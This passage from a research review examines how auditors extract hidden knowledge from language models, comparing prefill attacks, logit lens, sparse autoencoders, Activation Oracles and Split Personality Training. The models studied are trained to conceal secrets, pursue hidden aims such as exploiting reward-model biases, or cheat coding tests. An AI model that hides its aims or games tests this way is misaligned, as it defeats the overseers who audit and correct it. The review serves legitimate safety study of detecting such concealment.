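$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_l).$$

Here $h_l$ is the list of activations, the matrix $W$ gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "smile", "happy" and "the" were the only tokens and had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

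In the model whose word was "smile", the probability of that word peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it. To guess the word, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response. They then discarded the tokens the model had written and chose the remaining token with the highest average.

The other tool was a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a long list:

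$$f = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

An autoencoder of this kind is trained to reconstruct $h$ accurately with few active features, which often match concepts people recognize. The one used here had about 16,000 features. Feature 9936 corresponded to "smile" and was strongly active while the model gave hints about that word.

| Method | Words found at least once in ten responses | Accuracy over all responses |
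|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

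Cywiński and colleagues conclude that the internal methods can reliably extract the word, which seems too generous. The logit lens had five guesses per response, or up to 50 different words over ten responses, yet it found fewer secrets than a model that read the hints and named at most ten words. The researchers give that comparison little weight because a model hiding a harmful aim would not give hints. This is a fair point about future models, but it also means Taboo can't show whether internal methods find anything that ordinary behavior doesn't reveal.

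### When prompting beat internal methods

In October 2025 the same four researchers and three others published *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues), which kept the Taboo game and added two kinds of secret. One model gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. Another receives an extra instruction in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and must follow the instruction without revealing it.

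A smaller language model played the auditor. It saw one response, along with the output of one elicitation method, and guessed the secret. These are the results when the prompt asked for the secret directly:

| Information given to the auditor | Taboo word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt and response only | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Logit lens | 4% | 21 | 66% |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 3% | 52 | 58% |
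| Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 1% | 26 | 87% |
| A response whose opening the researchers wrote | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| A user message written by the model | 7% | 97 | 98% |

The middle column shows a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses, and the other columns show how often a single guess was right.

The last two methods need no access to activations. In a prefill attack, researchers write the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the other method, they have the model write the user's next message. Training taught the model to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but it may not do so when writing as the user.

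Nothing worked well on Taboo. The training strongly suppresses the secret word in English, and prompts that asked for it in another language did notably better. The internal methods probably failed because the model can refuse a direct question without using the word. When the prompt asked for a hint instead, the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42% to 84%. So a tool that reads activations may miss a fact that the model stores in its weights but isn't using at that moment.

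The way researchers plant a secret also affects which methods can find it. In an earlier draft, the team had trained the Taboo and gender models only on data about their secrets. This biased the models' activations toward the secret and made internal methods unrealistically effective on Taboo. The team then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. The May models were trained only on the game, so the results on them may be too good for the same reason.

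### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate 56 models. They made these by combining 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, with two ways of installing them and two ways of training the model not to confess. To install a behavior, they used either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it.

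The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue as plain text. The same kind of help raised the rate to 53.2% when the target wrote user messages and 51.6% when it continued prefilled answers. Without the helper, these three methods made no real difference.

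Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points. Testing a tool on models with only one kind of training could therefore give a very misleading picture of how well it works.

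The agent can also fail to use helpful evidence that a tool produces. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Auditing is harder in this respect than ELK as ARC posed it, because an auditor also has to work out what to ask. ARC starts with a known question, such as whether the diamond is still there.

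### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The question they give the oracle contains placeholders. At each one they add a recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, after scaling $v$ to the same length as $h$:

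$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If $h=(3,4)$, its length is 5. An activation $v=(0,10)$ then adds $(0,5)$, and the result is $(3,9)$.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. They answered questions about another model's instructions, such as what tone it should use. They answered yes-or-no questions about texts, including whether a statement was true. They also predicted the words just before or after a recorded stretch of activations. None of the activations came from models with planted secrets.

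On the Taboo models, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. On the coded instructions, it scored 59, compared with 52. Both results clearly improve on other internal methods, but prefill attacks had scored 96 on the same coded instructions.

In ARC's terms, an Activation Oracle is a reporter, and it learns from questions that people can answer, as in ARC's first strategy. The oracle might reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as anyone reading that text would. Researchers call this failure text inversion, and it closely resembles ARC's human simulator.

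Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could recover information that was not in the prompt. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, recorded activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favorite food. The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model with no oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Reconstructing the prompt can't produce these answers, so the oracles were getting some information beyond the text, though not much.

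The oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with better training questions. They had another model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that is hard to answer by reading the first. The oracle has to answer it from the target model's activations on the first part. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still call the capability gains marginal and say that in many settings one can learn the same thing by reading the model's reasoning.

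Repeating the question can filter out some wrong answers. On the Taboo task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but this left answers for only 19.4% of cases. The method helps with random errors but would not catch a human simulator, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

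### Split Personality Training

An auditor can also try to get an honest account from the model itself. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) add a small set of weights to a model and switch them on only after it has finished an answer, so the weights can't affect that answer. With them on, the model acts as an "honest persona" that reviews the answer and marks it as a pass or a fail.

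Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the training reviews. It also writes each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encourages misbehavior, such as flattering the author of a weak essay. The target model answers under one set, and Claude sees both when it reviews the answer. Dietz and colleagues show Claude both sets because, if someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the persona would most easily learn to simulate that person.

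ARC considered a similar idea in 2021, in which a trusted operator tampers with the vault and then says what happened. ARC's counterexample to that idea applies here too. The persona could learn to simulate a reviewer who has seen both sets of instructions, and it would then miss any problem the reviewer couldn't recognize.

Dietz and colleagues tested the method on an open copy of Anthropic's model with the hidden aim. The copy is built on Llama 3.3 70B and exploits reward model biases that are fictional, so an outside reader has no reason to know about them. Half of the answers in the test exploited a bias.

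| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the added weights | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract compares the persona's 96% average with a baseline of nearly 0%, but the baseline figure is only the share of exploiting answers it caught, and its average is 50%. The most useful comparison is with ordinary Llama, which shows what a reader can infer from the answers alone. The persona did much better, and its reviews often named the bias and even the invented Oxford study from the model's training. This is good evidence that it used knowledge an outsider lacked.

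The result is weaker evidence that the persona can tell what the model was doing while it wrote the answer. The biases are stored in the model's weights, so the persona could read the finished answer, recognize a familiar bias and flag it. When the researchers kept the added weights off while the model processed the answer, leaving the persona to work from the original activations, the average fell to between 85% and 87%. The best version's higher average evidently did not come from access to the original activations.

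On Qwen3-14B, the persona was 90.6% accurate on kinds of misbehavior not in its training, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. But without specific training, it was very poor at detecting made-up statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case it would have no hidden knowledge to report.

### What a planted secret leaves out

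Like the 2021 problem, auditing requires people to find out what a model knows when they can't trust its answers. It also looks for information that outsiders could not have supplied themselves. But as in the earlier experiments, the answers are ordinary human ideas, such as a noun, a gender or a habit of flattery, and success on a few families of models is weak evidence about ARC's worst case.

The models also give wrong answers for different reasons. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to conceal something it would otherwise say, and a prefill attack gets around that training. ARC's human simulator has no such training. If someone began its answer with "The truth about the diamond is", it would still say that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the video would believe that. The success of prefill attacks is therefore encouraging for uncovering what models have been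 trained to conceal, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would work in the case of the perfect screen.

Some researchers have studied concealment that arose in commercial development instead of planted secrets. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 generate questions about topics that Chinese models censor. They tested methods on 90 of these questions that Qwen3 32B, one such model, tended to answer inaccurately. They took the correct answers from over 1,500 facts that they collected from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had another model check. Three methods worked most reliably: having the model continue plain text outside the chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and training it on general examples of honesty.

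This setting is more realistic, but unlike planted secrets, the facts are public outside the censors' reach, so a reporter that repeats what well-informed people believe would do well.

### What happened to the name

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists "Extracting latent knowledge" as a branch of interpretability, with an estimated 20 to 40 full-time researchers. That entry includes EleutherAI's library for CCS and the two 2025 studies by Cywiński and colleagues. This supports the view that ELK has become part of a larger field, although the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

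Not all researchers in that field connect their work to ARC's problem. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses "ELK" in its method's name but does not cite the 2021 report.

| Work | Stated aim | Cites the 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues, May 2025 | Eliciting latent knowledge | Yes |
| Cywiński and colleagues, October 2025 | Eliciting secret knowledge | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Answering questions about activations | No |
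| Sheshadri and colleagues | Finding hidden behaviors | No |
| Dietz and colleagues | Revealing latent knowledge | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | Eliciting latent knowledge | No |

Some researchers knew about ELK even though their papers didn't cite the 2021 report. Cywiński, Ryd and their co-authors cited it in May but had dropped both the citation and the word "latent" by October. Samuel Marks, who had won one of ARC's prizes, co-wrote three of the four papers in the table that don't cite the report.

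Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the ELK problem in 2021, and Burns and colleagues introduced CCS in 2022. Park and colleagues wrongly write that Mallen and co-authors formally introduced the problem in 2023 and proposed CCS as a way to solve it. The 2023 paper is about quirky models.

A more serious problem is that the method can't run on a question whose answer nobody knows. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that separate the correct answer from the wrong ones, checks which of them make the correct answer more likely, and strengthens those features until the model gives that answer. The first two steps require someone to supply the correct answer. Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for CCS, but the six results in their main table average 83.4% for their method and 74.0% for CCS.
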